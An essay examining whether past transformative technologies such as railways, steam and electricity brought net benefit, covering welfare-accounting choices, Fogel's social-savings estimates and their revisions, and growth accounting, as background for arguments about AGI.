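# Have transformative technologies brought net benefit? The historical record and what it suggests for AGI

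## What counts as a transformative technology and a net benefit

The argument from history is one of the most common reasons people give for expecting artificial intelligence (AI) to turn out well. It holds that people feared steam engines, railways, electricity and aircraft, that those technologies left the world better off, and that the next frightening technology will probably do the same. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, states the conclusion in the rest of the title, "History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, makes a narrower comparison between current fears about automation and those of the 1960s.

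The argument depends on two claims, that earlier transformative technologies went well and that AGI will be like them. Both are vague until we specify which technologies count, who must be better off, compared with what, and by when. Two people can agree on every fact about the railways and still disagree about whether they did more good than harm, because they are considering different groups of people, alternatives or periods.

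### Invention, first use and diffusion

Invention is when someone gets a technology to work, first use is when someone puts it to a practical job, and diffusion is its spread into general use, which can take generations. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, trace the development of electricity and magnetism back at least 200 years before the telegraph of the early nineteenth century. The practical dynamo came in 1867, and most factories and homes adopted electric power later still. Often these transitions have no single date. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey note that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but exactly when it became one is debatable.

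Most of a technology's benefits and harms come as its use spreads, which takes more than buying equipment. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb emphasise co-invention, meaning the new processes and products that users have to work out before they benefit from a technology. They cite research on hospitals that adopted electronic medical records, which found that those without a large local pool of health-IT workers still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years later.

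### General-purpose technologies

Technologies like steam power and electricity are usually called general-purpose technologies, a term that comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. By their definition, industries across most of the economy can use such a technology, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that use it.

That last trait creates a feedback loop. A better electric motor makes it worthwhile for a factory to redesign its machines, and the redesigned machines raise demand for motors, which gives motor makers more reason to improve their motors. Bekar and colleagues describe how steam-powered factories ran their machines off a central drive shaft, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand close to it. Once each machine had its own motor, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work,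 which helped prepare the way for Ford's assembly line. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as a contrast, because it permanently raised output per hour but its contribution to growth faded once the market was saturated.

Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar drew up the best-known list in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*. It has 24 entries:

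- From prehistory and antiquity: the domestication of plants, the domestication of animals, the smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze and iron.
- From the Middle Ages to the sixteenth century: the waterwheel, the three-masted sailing ship and printing.
- From the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries: the steam engine, the factory system, the railway, the iron steamship, the internal combustion engine and electricity.
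- From the twentieth century onward: the motor vehicle, the airplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

Critics find the category loose. In a review of the book *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) asked why ships qualify and the screw does not, when almost every mechanical device uses screws. He also doubted whether "factory production" is a technique at all. The economic historian Alexander Field pointed out that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can have huge effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses and hardly matters. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen has close substitutes and a general-purpose technology has none, though they concede that the boundary is "a matter of degree". But the substitutes test has problems too. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic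 Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, observe that electricity, which everyone includes in the category, competed hard with gas for the household market in the 1930s.

Some scholars count only two or three transformative technologies since the Industrial Revolution. Others apply the label more widely. In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) found that it had been applied to carbon nanotubes, 3D printing and a technique for recombining DNA.

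This may not matter much for the theory of economic growth, where a modeller needs only a class of technologies with some traits in common and the boundaries can be vague. It matters more for the claim that these technologies nearly always turned out well, because that claim rests on a count of cases, which depends on who chose them.

The list of general-purpose technologies also includes only those that spread widely, so it omits ones that stalled, as hydrogen fuel cells have so far. It omits nuclear weapons too. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) calls a technology transformative if it causes change that no motivated group could practically reverse. By that standard, nuclear weapons transformed war and international relations, although few people would call them general-purpose. The historical record is therefore less reassuring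 when it includes all transformative technologies than when it includes only general-purpose ones.

The definition also doesn't require that a technology make anyone better off. Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave economic effects out of it so that researchers can investigate what those effects are. Lasers, for example, meet their criteria but caused no great upheaval because they fitted easily into the existing economy. Some writing on AI, such as *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024), moves rather quickly from AI's general-purpose traits to optimism about large benefits. Those traits are reason to expect large effects, but they don't establish whether the effects will be good.

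Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider the term poorly defined and point out that AI could change society enormously without reaching that level.

### Net benefit as a difference between two histories

The net benefit of a technology is the welfare of everyone who counts, over a stated period, in the history with the technology, minus their welfare in the history without it. As a sum:

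B(T) = Σₜ [ Σᵢ w(i, t, with) − Σⱼ w(j, t, without) ], for years t = 1, 2, …, T

Here w is one individual's welfare in one year, and T is the number of years in the period. The letters i and j differ because the two histories contain different people, since a technology that changes where people live and whom they marry also changes who is born. Five choices determine whether B is positive or negative: what the history without the technology looks like, whose welfare is counted, how long the period is, what unit w is in, and how to treat risk.

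### The history without the technology

The counterfactual is what would have happened had the technology not existed or come later, which nobody can observe. Cave and colleagues, who studied five general-purpose technologies, say that there is often no suitable base case for measuring impact, and that earlier and accompanying technologies also shaped each one's effects.

A technology's net benefit is best judged against a world that never had it, which is easy to confuse with a world that suddenly loses it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that getting rid of electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life by disrupting healthcare and trade, but this measures how much we depend on electricity. A world that had never had it would have built its hospitals and cities around something else, so the benefit of having electricity is presumably smaller than the harm of losing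 it now. For some uses, the benefit would still be very large. Bekar and colleagues suggest that semaphore and fast mail could replace the telephone, but that nothing could replace the high-speed computer.

Comparing the world with a technology to the world without it also requires specifying the conditions under which the technology is used. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, expects AI's full economic impact to depend on organisation, distribution and policy choices, and the same holds for older technologies. A railway, for example, can have different effects under different laws. For AGI, the relevant comparison is often between AGI soon and AGI later, or between one way of building it and another, and people who argue from history rarely say which they mean.

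### Whose welfare counts

The three-masted sailing ship made ocean trade possible on a new scale, and joint-stock companies and marine insurance developed alongside it. Such ships also carried enslaved people from West Africa to the colonies. A tally of European incomes would omit the harm to them, which was the largest harm. Few people would now defend that omission, but many historical statistics cover only one country and so leave out everyone outside it.

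People who exist in only one of the two histories pose a harder problem. Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts* describes how, in England before the Industrial Revolution, a rise in wages meant that more children survived, and the population grew until wages fell back to subsistence. A better plough then eventually led to more people at about the old income. This raised total welfare, if those extra lives were worth living, but hardly changed average welfare. The sum above adds totals. Someone who cares about averages would divide each side by its population first, and could reach a different verdict on most pre-industrial technology.

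Transformative technologies also affect animals. The domestication of animals is on the list of 24, and later technologies, such as refrigeration and the mass production of poultry, let people raise far more of them. People now slaughter tens of billions of land animals a year for food, most of them chickens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of farming technologies makes 8 billion people better off by 1 unit a year each. Because of these technologies, 20 billion more chickens are alive at any time, each with a life that is bad for the chicken by 1 unit a year. If a chicken's unit counts m times as much as a person's, the yearly total in billions is 8 − 20m. The total is +8 if chickens do not count (m = 0), +6 at m = 0.1, and −2 at m = 0.5. The technologies are a net benefit only if m is below 0.4.

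People disagree about m, and some would put it far below 0.4. They also disagree about whether to subtract the 20m. Anyone who thinks a farmed chicken's life is on balance worth living should add it instead, which makes the technology look better than it did when only people were counted. No one can calculate the total without settling these questions. The usual claim that technology has made the world better off assumes that m is zero, though this assumption is mostly unstated.

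### How long the period is

A hypothetical technology arrives in a population that stays at 1 million, where each generation lasts 30 years. The first generation is forced out of work and into crowded towns. Their children are slightly better off than they would have been without the technology, and every later generation is much better off.

| Years | Gain or loss per person per year | Total for the generation | Running total |
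|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | −2 | −60 million | −60 million |
| 31–60 | +0.5 | +15 million | −45 million |
| 61–90 | +2 | +60 million | +15 million |
| 91–120 | +2 | +60 million | +75 million |

An observer who adds up the harms and benefits after 30 or 60 years correctly finds a net harm. The running total turns positive about halfway through year 83, and by year 120 an equally correct calculation shows a large net benefit.

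Economists often discount the future, giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. At 3 per cent a year, the first generation's loss comes to about 39 million units and all later gains, even if they go on for ever, to about 15 million, so the total never turns positive. Many philosophers reject discounting welfare merely because it comes later, and without discounting the later gains eventually far outweigh the loss. Either way, the people in the first row have lost. Treating their great-grandchildren's gains as cancelling that loss is a moral judgement that the first generation might not have accepted.

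### What unit to use

Most long-run evidence is about income, because income records go back furthest and cover the most places. Halperin defends income per person as a yardstick, noting that people in richer countries report more satisfaction with life, live longer, lose fewer babies and work fewer hours. Halperin also warns that these are correlations. They hold between countries and do not guarantee that when a particular technology raises income, health will improve in the same decade. Income can also miss harms that have no price, such as carbon dioxide emissions, which are higher per person in richer countries.

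Some measures hardly track welfare at all. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chart the Industrial Revolution using output and war-making capacity, and follow the historian Ian Morris in treating war-making capacity as a measure of long-term human progress. It is a fair measure of what societies can do, but using it for w would count the machine gun as a gain.

### How to treat risk

A historian measures the one outcome that happened, but someone deciding whether to go ahead with a technology has to weigh every possible outcome by its probability. Suppose a technology has a 95 per cent chance of a gain of 100 and a 5 per cent chance of a loss of 3,000. The expected value is 95 − 150, or −55, so it is a bad bet, yet 19 times out of 20 the historian will record a success. A risk-averse person would turn it down even at better odds. The historical record shows how past gambles turned out, but it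 is a much poorer guide to how dangerous they were, especially when the possible loss was a catastrophe that would have left no one to record it.

### The kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a technology, so researchers have had to rely on indirect evidence. Economists have calculated what the same work would have cost with the next-best technology, and have looked for an invention's effect in national growth statistics. They have compared places that got electricity early with places that got it late, and have run trials that randomly selected which households got a cheap connection. Wage series, skeletons and death records give some idea of how the first generations fared. Aviation has an operating record of more than a century, and old forecasts can be compared with what happened. Historians' case studies offer evidence on whether the machine or the society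 around it caused the results. Where there is no record, as with disasters that have not yet happened, researchers have to rely on theory.

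## How much one invention added: railways and steam

The simplest way to estimate what a technology added is to calculate how much more the same work would have cost without it. Economists call this extra cost the social saving and usually express it as a share of national income. The economic historian Robert Fogel devised the measure in the early 1960s to test the almost undisputed view that the railway was, as he put it in a 1962 article, "the sine qua non of American economic growth". That view credited the railway with driving western farming, the rise of the corporation and the growth of modern manufacturing. Fogel's 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, argued that the country could have managed almost as well without railways.

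### Pricing 1890 without railways

Fogel took the freight that railways carried in 1890 and held it fixed. He worked out what it would have cost to send the same goods between the same places by canal, river and wagon, then subtracted the actual cost by rail:

social saving = (cost per ton without railways − cost per ton with railways) × tons carried

Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, lists freight rates from Fogel's book. Moving a ton one mile cost 0.63 cents by rail, 0.49 cents by river and 23.1 cents by wagon, and each transfer between vehicles cost another 50 cents a ton. So water was cheaper per mile than rail, and wagons cost about 37 times as much as rail and 47 times as much as water. Here is what those rates imply for one ton of wheat, with invented distances:

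| | With the railway | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wagon from the farm | 10 miles, $2.31 | 30 miles, $6.93 |
| Transfer | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Long haul | 800 miles by rail, $5.04 | 1,000 miles by water, $4.90 |
| Total | $7.85 | $12.33 |

The railway saves $4.48 a ton. If the region ships a million tons a year and has an income of $200 million, the social saving is $4.48 million, or 2.2 per cent of income. All of it comes from the shorter wagon trip, since the long haul is slightly cheaper by water. The same was largely true of Fogel's real figures. Leunig's survey of this research, *Social savings* (2010), notes that replacing wagons accounted for 85 per cent of the saving in one of Fogel's main estimates.

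Fogel began with farm goods travelling from the Midwest to the East and South. He added allowances to the water rates for lost cargo, slower journeys and the months when canals froze. The saving from using railways came to $73 million, or 0.6 per cent of national product. Davis points out in a review of the book that the saving would have reached only 1.3 per cent if the railways had carried everything free.

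Shorter trips from farms to local markets mattered more. Fogel assumed that land more than 40 miles from navigable water would not have been farmed without railways. He counted the loss on that land as its full annual rent, about $154 million, because a railway cannot add more to the value of land than the land yields. Extra freight costs on the remaining land came to $94 million. The total for agriculture was $321 million, or 2.7 per cent of national product, and Fogel thought that 5,000 miles of new canals and some better roads would have reduced it further. His estimate for all freight, excluding passengers, was at most 4.7 per cent.

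He meant this as an upper limit. If freight had cost more, people would have shipped less and farmed closer to the rivers wherever that left them better off than paying the higher rates. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of The Contribution of a New Technology*, suggests as a rule of thumb that allowing for these changes would roughly halve the usual estimates for freight.

### Why a small number mattered

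In a growing economy, a loss of 5 per cent amounts to a delay. Davis writes that without the invention of railways, America would have reached its income per head of 1 January 1890 by 31 March 1890. This overstates Fogel's case. At growth of 2 per cent a year, three months makes up a loss of only half a per cent, which is about the figure for long-distance farm trade alone. Making up 4.7 per cent would take nearly two and a half years, still a short delay for something historians had thought indispensable.

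The result also seemed to apply well beyond railways. According to Davis, Fogel's work indicated that no other industry was likely to have mattered more, so if railways were not indispensable, nothing else was either. Growth must then have come from many improvements, each of which the country could have done without. Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?* describes the book as "a general parable" about products that are supposedly changing the world. On this reading, delaying or losing any one technology does much less harm than its supporters suppose.

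Fogel's argument about adoption is probably his most useful for judging other technologies. Rapid adoption shows that a technology is better than the one it replaces, but not how much better. People had treated the railways' quick spread and their takeover of most traffic as proof of their importance. But if rail had been only a fraction of a cent cheaper than canals and otherwise identical, shippers would still have abandoned the canals, and the country would have been hardly any richer.

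The American figure was small largely because rivers and canals offered an alternative to railways. Fogel calculated that if wagons had been the only alternative, the social saving would have exceeded a third of national income. Estimates for countries with few canals are much higher. Crafts's table gives 31.5 per cent for Mexican freight in 1910 and 18 per cent for Brazil in 1913, against 4.1 per cent for England and Wales in 1865. These comparisons are rough because different scholars made different assumptions. Even for the United States in 1890, the economic historian Albert Fishlow still thought the true figure was at least 10 per cent.

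### Steam engines in 1800

The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann applied the same method to British steam engines in a 1978 book. He found, as Leunig reports, that all the steam engines at work in 1800 were worth about 0.2 per cent of GDP. James Watt's improvements, which schoolbooks often credit with starting the Industrial Revolution, accounted for roughly half of that. Another study put the value of turnpikes, or toll roads, at 1.65 per cent of national income in 1815, about eight times the figure for steam engines.

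The date explains much of the low figure for steam. In 1800 Britain had only about 12,000 horsepower of Watt engines and no railways or steamships, and steam's main effect on growth came decades later. A social saving covers a single year, so a low figure early in a technology's life is weak evidence about its eventual value. Some innovations produce sizeable savings much sooner. Leunig calculates that Ford's assembly line cut the price of the Model T enough to produce a social saving of about 1 per cent of American GDP in 1916, less than a decade after the car went on sale.

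### Benefits beyond the freight bill

The economist Paul David replied to Fogel in 1969 that the method counted only savings on transport. When freight gets cheaper, a factory can sell to customers further away, and if larger factories have lower costs, its goods become cheaper too. David suggested that such benefits could be ten times the social saving. Leunig considers this a very strong claim, and a weaker one because David named no industry where it happened. Leunig does offer an example himself. By 1897 the mail-order firm Sears had a 786-page catalogue, and a business of that size needed fast, reliable delivery across the country, which canals were poorly suited to provide. David's point is sound, but the factor of ten is doubtful. Crafts cites simulations in which gains of this kind, including those from firms clustering together, raise the total benefit by as much as 50 per cent.

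Fogel also assumed that boats would have charged the same rates in 1890 if railways had never competed with them. The economists Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz disputed this, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* (2001) recounts. Dock workers at places like New Orleans, where cargo had to change vessels, could charge almost as if they had a monopoly on the whole route, and earned two to three times as much per hour as other freight handlers. Railways let shippers bypass them. Without that competition, water transport would have been more expensive and Fogel's alternative to railways less attractive.

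### Market access

Economists can now estimate the effects of railways from county records, but comparing counties with and without a line is misleading. A new line may take customers from a river town 50 miles off. The counties along the line then pull ahead partly because others have lost business, so the comparison overstates the growth that the railway caused.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, a paper that shares its title with Fogel's book, dealt with this by measuring each county's market access, meaning how cheaply it could trade with people everywhere else. For a county o, a close approximation is

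MA(o) = Σ L(d) × τ(o, d)^(−θ), summed over every other county d

L(d) is the population of county d. The term τ is the cost of goods on arrival as a multiple of their cost at the start, so 1.2 means that freight adds 20 per cent. The exponent θ sets how sharply trade falls as freight gets more expensive, and they estimated it at 8.22. They assumed that a ton of goods is worth $35, which gives the trip in the table above a τ of 1.22 with the railway and 1.35 without it. Losing the railway therefore cuts the distant market's contribution to the county's access by 56 per cent. A railway hundreds of miles away can also change a county's access, so the measure includes harm to the river town as well as gains along the line.

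Donaldson and Hornbeck mapped American waterways and railways and computed the cheapest route between every pair of counties to measure each county's access to markets. Between 1870 and 1890, farmland values rose more where access improved more. They used land values because land cannot move, so when a place becomes better to farm, the gain should show up in the price of its land. They then removed every railway from the 1890 map, recalculated each county's access, and estimated that American farmland would have lost 60 per cent of its value. Converted into a yearly sum at the mortgage rates of the time, the loss was 3.22 per cent of national product.

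This estimate is only a little above Fogel's 2.7 per cent for agriculture, but the method could not have produced a much larger one, because losing all the country's farmland would have cost 5.35 per cent of national product a year, according to the paper's draft (Donaldson and Hornbeck 2013). The estimate also leaves out gains to other industries and to innovation.

Fogel thought that, without railways, extra canals would make up about 30 per cent of the loss on trade within regions, whereas the draft estimates that they would make up only 13 per cent of the whole loss. Canals could bring much of the Midwest within 40 miles of water, but by 1890 the average farm was a 10-mile wagon trip from a railway. Wagons cost 23 cents a mile, so the extra distance to a canal would have been expensive.

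### Why the estimate grew to a quarter of GDP

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, studied factories instead of farms and reached a far larger estimate, that without railways in 1890 the United States would have lost 26.7 per cent of its annual GDP. Unlike earlier estimates, theirs accounts for market distortions, which are anything that keeps businesses producing less than would be worthwhile for society, such as monopoly pricing or difficulty in borrowing.

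Suppose a factory sells a plough for $100, and a farmer would pay up to $101 for it. Without railways, freight costs $2 more, the price rises to $102, and the farmer doesn't buy. In a competitive market with no distortions, the plough also costs about $100 to make, so the lost sale costs society $1. Fogel's method counts the full $2, which is why his figure was an upper limit.

Now suppose the factory has market power and the plough costs only $80 to make. The lost sale destroys $21 of value, the difference between what the plough was worth to the farmer and what it cost to produce. Fogel's method still gives a loss of only $2. When output is worth more than it costs, any fall in output causes a loss that isn't included in the freight bill, so the social saving is no longer an upper limit.

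Hornbeck and Rotemberg found signs of such distortions in the census of manufactures, where businesses' spending on materials, labour and capital averaged about 80 per cent of their revenue. They compared 1,802 counties between 1860 and 1880. In counties where market access grew by one standard deviation more, the surplus of manufacturing revenue over costs grew by about 20 per cent more. Total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently counties turned inputs into output, hardly changed, and the counties gained by having more factories of much the same kind.

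The national estimate depends heavily on what would have happened to the population. Many people came to America from abroad, and fewer would presumably have come to a country without railways. Hornbeck and Rotemberg calculated several versions:

| Assumed US population in 1890 without railways | Lost surplus of output over costs, % of GDP | Fall in workers' real wages, % |
|---|---|---|
| 66% smaller | 26.7 | 0 (by assumption) |
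| 51% smaller | 20 | 13 |
| 33% smaller | 14 | 22 |
| Unchanged | 5.5 | 32.7 |

The headline figure of about a quarter of GDP comes from a version of the model in which America has only a third of its actual population. The rest live elsewhere, and the model assumes that the workers who remain are as well off as they were with the railways. Much of the loss therefore comes from America having fewer people, so the figure doesn't mean that Americans would be a quarter poorer. When the population stays the same, the loss of surplus is only 5.5 per cent, or 8.2 per cent with Fogel's freight savings added. But workers fare worst in that version, because they have to crowd onto land near the waterways and goods cost more. Their real wages fall by about a third, which may be the most important number in the table for judging net benefit.

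Fogel's canals would have done little to offset the loss of the railways here either, reducing it only from 26.7 to 23.5 per cent of GDP. If the railways had remained but charged twice as much, the loss would have been 8.7 per cent.

These figures rest on uncertain assumptions. Hornbeck and Rotemberg had no comparable records for farms, so their main estimate assumes that farming was as distorted as manufacturing. If only manufacturing was distorted, the loss falls from 26.7 to 16.5 per cent. Part of the gap between revenue and costs may also have been a reward for risk, or costs that the census missed, and if there was no true gap, the additional loss disappears. *Tracks to Modernity* (2025), a study of Denmark, nevertheless accepts the larger role for railways and takes the American findings to show that they were "a crucial factor" in long-term growth. Fogel's 5 per cent was probably too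 low, but by how much depends mostly on migration and on how reliable the 80 per cent figure is.

### Who kept the gains

Railway companies received only a small part of this value. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the money invested in American railways returned 48 per cent a year to society in 1890, and that the companies captured 7 per cent of that return. The gap was narrower in Britain. Crafts cites estimates of about 15 per cent a year for society and 5 per cent for investors, who earned less partly because rival lines and coastal ships kept fares and freight rates down.

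In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus studied who benefited from innovation across the whole economy. He compared productivity growth with profits and prices in American businesses from 1948 to 2001. Profits would rise if innovators kept the benefit of lower costs, and prices would fall if competition forced them to pass it on. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. They captured around 7 per cent at first, but their advantage wore off quickly as others caught up.

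This is good evidence for part of the optimists' case, since it suggests that buyers usually get most of the benefit even when an industry makes its owners rich. But it is an average for one country with fairly competitive markets, and buyers might get a smaller share from a technology that a few firms could keep to themselves. It also covers only buyers and sellers, so it leaves out workers who lost their jobs to an innovation and people who lived next to the factory.

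### Costs outside the calculation

The railway estimates also leave out most of the harm that railways did to people, because they measure freight, land prices and factory output. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, counted more than 6,000 people killed on American railways in the year to June 1890, about 2,450 of them railway workers. A fair comparison would subtract the deaths that wagons and steamboats would have caused if they had carried the traffic instead, but none of these studies attempts this. The estimates also omit coal smoke from locomotives, which was an externality, a cost that fell on people living near the tracks who had no part in the transaction.

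The largest omission is the dispossession of Native Americans. The Pacific Railway Act of 1862, which launched the first transcontinental line, committed the government to ending Native title to land along the route "as rapidly as may be". Railways then brought in settlers and soldiers and carried out the crops that made the land valuable to settlers. They were not the only cause, since Native nations had lost most of Illinois and Iowa before the railways arrived. Working out how much of the later loss the railways caused would require separately estimating how much land Native nations would have lost without them.

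The social saving counts that loss as zero and the resulting farms as a gain. The largest item in Fogel's 2.7 per cent is $154 million in yearly rent from farmland far from navigable water. He estimated that three-quarters of the farmland value that would have disappeared without railways was in Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas. Native nations had held much of Nebraska and Kansas until the 1850s or later, but Fogel's calculation assumes that, without railways, land too far from the rivers would have had no value to anyone.

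## Why steam and electricity took decades to raise productivity

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but its social saving was still tiny three decades later. Economists use growth accounting, which divides a country's growth among its sources, to measure a technology's contribution over a century or more instead of in a single year.

### Growth accounting

Output per worker can grow because workers have more equipment, which economists call capital deepening. It can also grow because they get more out of the same equipment, which counts as growth in total factor productivity. As a formula:

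growth of output per worker = (capital's share of income × growth of capital per worker) + growth of total factor productivity

The formula assumes competitive markets, in which capital earns what it adds to output. If capital earns 40 per cent of national income, 1 per cent more capital per worker raises output per worker by 0.4 per cent. In Britain between 1831 and 1873, output per worker grew by about 1.15 per cent a year. Capital per worker grew by about 1 per cent a year, which accounts for 0.4 percentage points of that growth. The other 0.75 points were growth in total factor productivity. Economists calculate this as the growth left over, rather than measuring it directly, so it includes any errors in the other figures.

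Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used the same method to estimate the contribution of steam alone. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, steam horsepower per worker in Britain grew by 3.9 per cent a year, and income from steam engines made up about 2.2 per cent of national income. Multiplying the two gives a capital-deepening contribution of 0.09 percentage points a year. Over the same period, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. For the 9.66 million horsepower in use by 1910, this saved 1.84 per cent of GDP, or about 0.05 percentage points a year over the 40 years. Railways added another 0.07, bringing steam's total contribution to 0.21 percentage points a year.

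The table combines these results with estimates for electricity from Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*.

| Technology | Period | Contribution to annual growth, percentage points | Total over the period, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| | 1800–30 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| | 1830–50 | 0.20 | 4.0 |
| | 1850–70 | 0.38 | 7.6 |
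| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 | 8.4 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | about 0.35 | about 7 |
| | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 9.8 |
| Computing and communications, US businesses | 1974–90 | 0.68 | 11.6 |
| | 1991–95 | 0.87 | 4.4 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 | 10.7 |

Crafts gives 0.56 points a year for electricity over 1899–1929, which implies the figure of 0.35 before 1919. The electricity rows measure growth in total output, so they are slightly higher than they would be per worker. Unlike the other rows, they also include gains from reorganising factories. Those gains came to 0.7 points a year in the 1920s, and without them electricity would have added only about 0.3 in that decade.

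Steam added little to productivity growth at first because the economy used so little of it. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 per cent a year between 1760 and 1800, but income from steam engines was only 0.1 per cent of national income, so capital deepening contributed just 0.004 percentage points a year to productivity growth. However fast a new technology grows, it can't raise national productivity much until it makes up a noticeable part of the economy. In 1830 water still supplied as much power as steam. Early engines burned too much coal to compete in most places. They used about 30 pounds per horsepower-hour before Watt, compared with 12.5 for Watt's design and 5 for the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century. The annual cost of steam power in a Lancashire textile mill was the same in 1830 as in 1800, then fell by about 60 per cent by 1870.

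Steam's contributions to output per worker add up to about 21 per cent over 150 years, and only 1 point of that came before 1830. Computing contributed about 27 points in 28 years. Part of the difference arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds nearly 0.2 points a year to computing's contribution. Without it, computing's total would be about the same as steam's, but reached in less than a fifth of the time.

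Crafts estimates that steam's main productivity gains came about 80 years after Watt's engine, and electricity's about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s. Both lags depend on the starting date chosen. Counting from Thomas Newcomen's engine, which was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, would add more than half a century to steam's lag.

All these estimates also don't subtract the growth that alternatives to steam would have produced. A mill owner without a steam engine might have spent the money on a waterwheel, which would have raised output too. Growth accounting therefore measures how much growth came through steam, which is probably more than Britain would have lost without it, unless steam also had large indirect benefits that the figures miss.

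### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Paul David's *Computer and Dynamo* looked for clues in the history of electricity, which had also spread for decades before productivity surged. Most details of that history come from engineers of the time, whose accounts Devine (1983) used in *From Shafts to Wires* to trace how American factories changed.

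For most of the nineteenth century, a factory had one large steam engine or waterwheel that turned iron or steel shafts hung from the ceiling along each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts and belts ran all day, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

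Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. Most owners put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. In 1895, a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found one motor driving 1,200 looms this way. Motors made up less than 1 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1889, and still less than 5 per cent in 1899.

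During the 1890s some manufacturers began giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. Managers could run one workshop while the others stood idle, and new factories could have separate wings. Group motors typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was at most about 3 per cent of production costs, so the direct saving was under 1 per cent of those costs. Group motors were still a major form of electric drive in 1909, when electricity's share of capacity reached 25 per cent, and in 1919, when it reached 53 per cent.

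The next step was a motor for every machine. A few manufacturers had tried this before 1900, but it became the most common arrangement only around the 1920s, and by 1929 electricity's share was 78 per cent. Giving each machine its own motor often required five to seven times as much motor capacity, since each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers also had to redesign the machines. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised reports from manufacturers that their output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers.

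Without overhead shafts, factory buildings could also change. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes new single-storey factories that were cheaper to build because their walls no longer had to support heavy shafting. Materials moved through them in a line.

The gains appeared in the statistics at about this time. Devine's figures imply that American manufacturing output rose by 64 per cent between 1919 and 1929, while hours worked fell by 5 per cent and capital grew by only 8 per cent. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

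Electricity was probably not the only cause of the growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. That gave manufacturers a strong reason to use workers more efficiently, whatever powered their machines. Growth-accounting studies attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's productivity growth in manufacturing to electrification.

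Records from individual factories give a lower figure than Crocker's. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. Mills that electrified raised their total factor productivity by 9 per cent compared with mills that did not. They also installed more machines per worker, but this explained little of the gain, so most of it probably came from rearranging the work. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were considerably more productive than those that combined it with steam or water. This fits Devine's account, although the all-electric mills may have been newer or better managed.

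### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a factory takes time and labour, but national accounts mostly don't count the result as something of value. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that the accounts therefore understate the productivity of a new general-purpose technology at first and overstate it later.

Suppose a factory has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. For two years, 10 of them stop producing and work out a new layout. The factory now sells 90 units a year, and statisticians record a 10 per cent fall in productivity. They don't count the new layout, which is worth roughly the 10 units a year that the factory gave up to create it.

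In the third year all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units. Statisticians now credit all 15 extra units to higher productivity, but some are a return on the 20 units invested in the layout. If such investments normally earn 15 per cent a year, that return is 3 units and the true productivity gain is 12 units. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting level, roughly in the shape of a J.

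Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much hidden investment of this kind accompanied computers and software in the United States. When they counted it, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure. Their 2018 draft put the gap at 11.3 per cent at the end of 2004, so official statistics missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between those dates.

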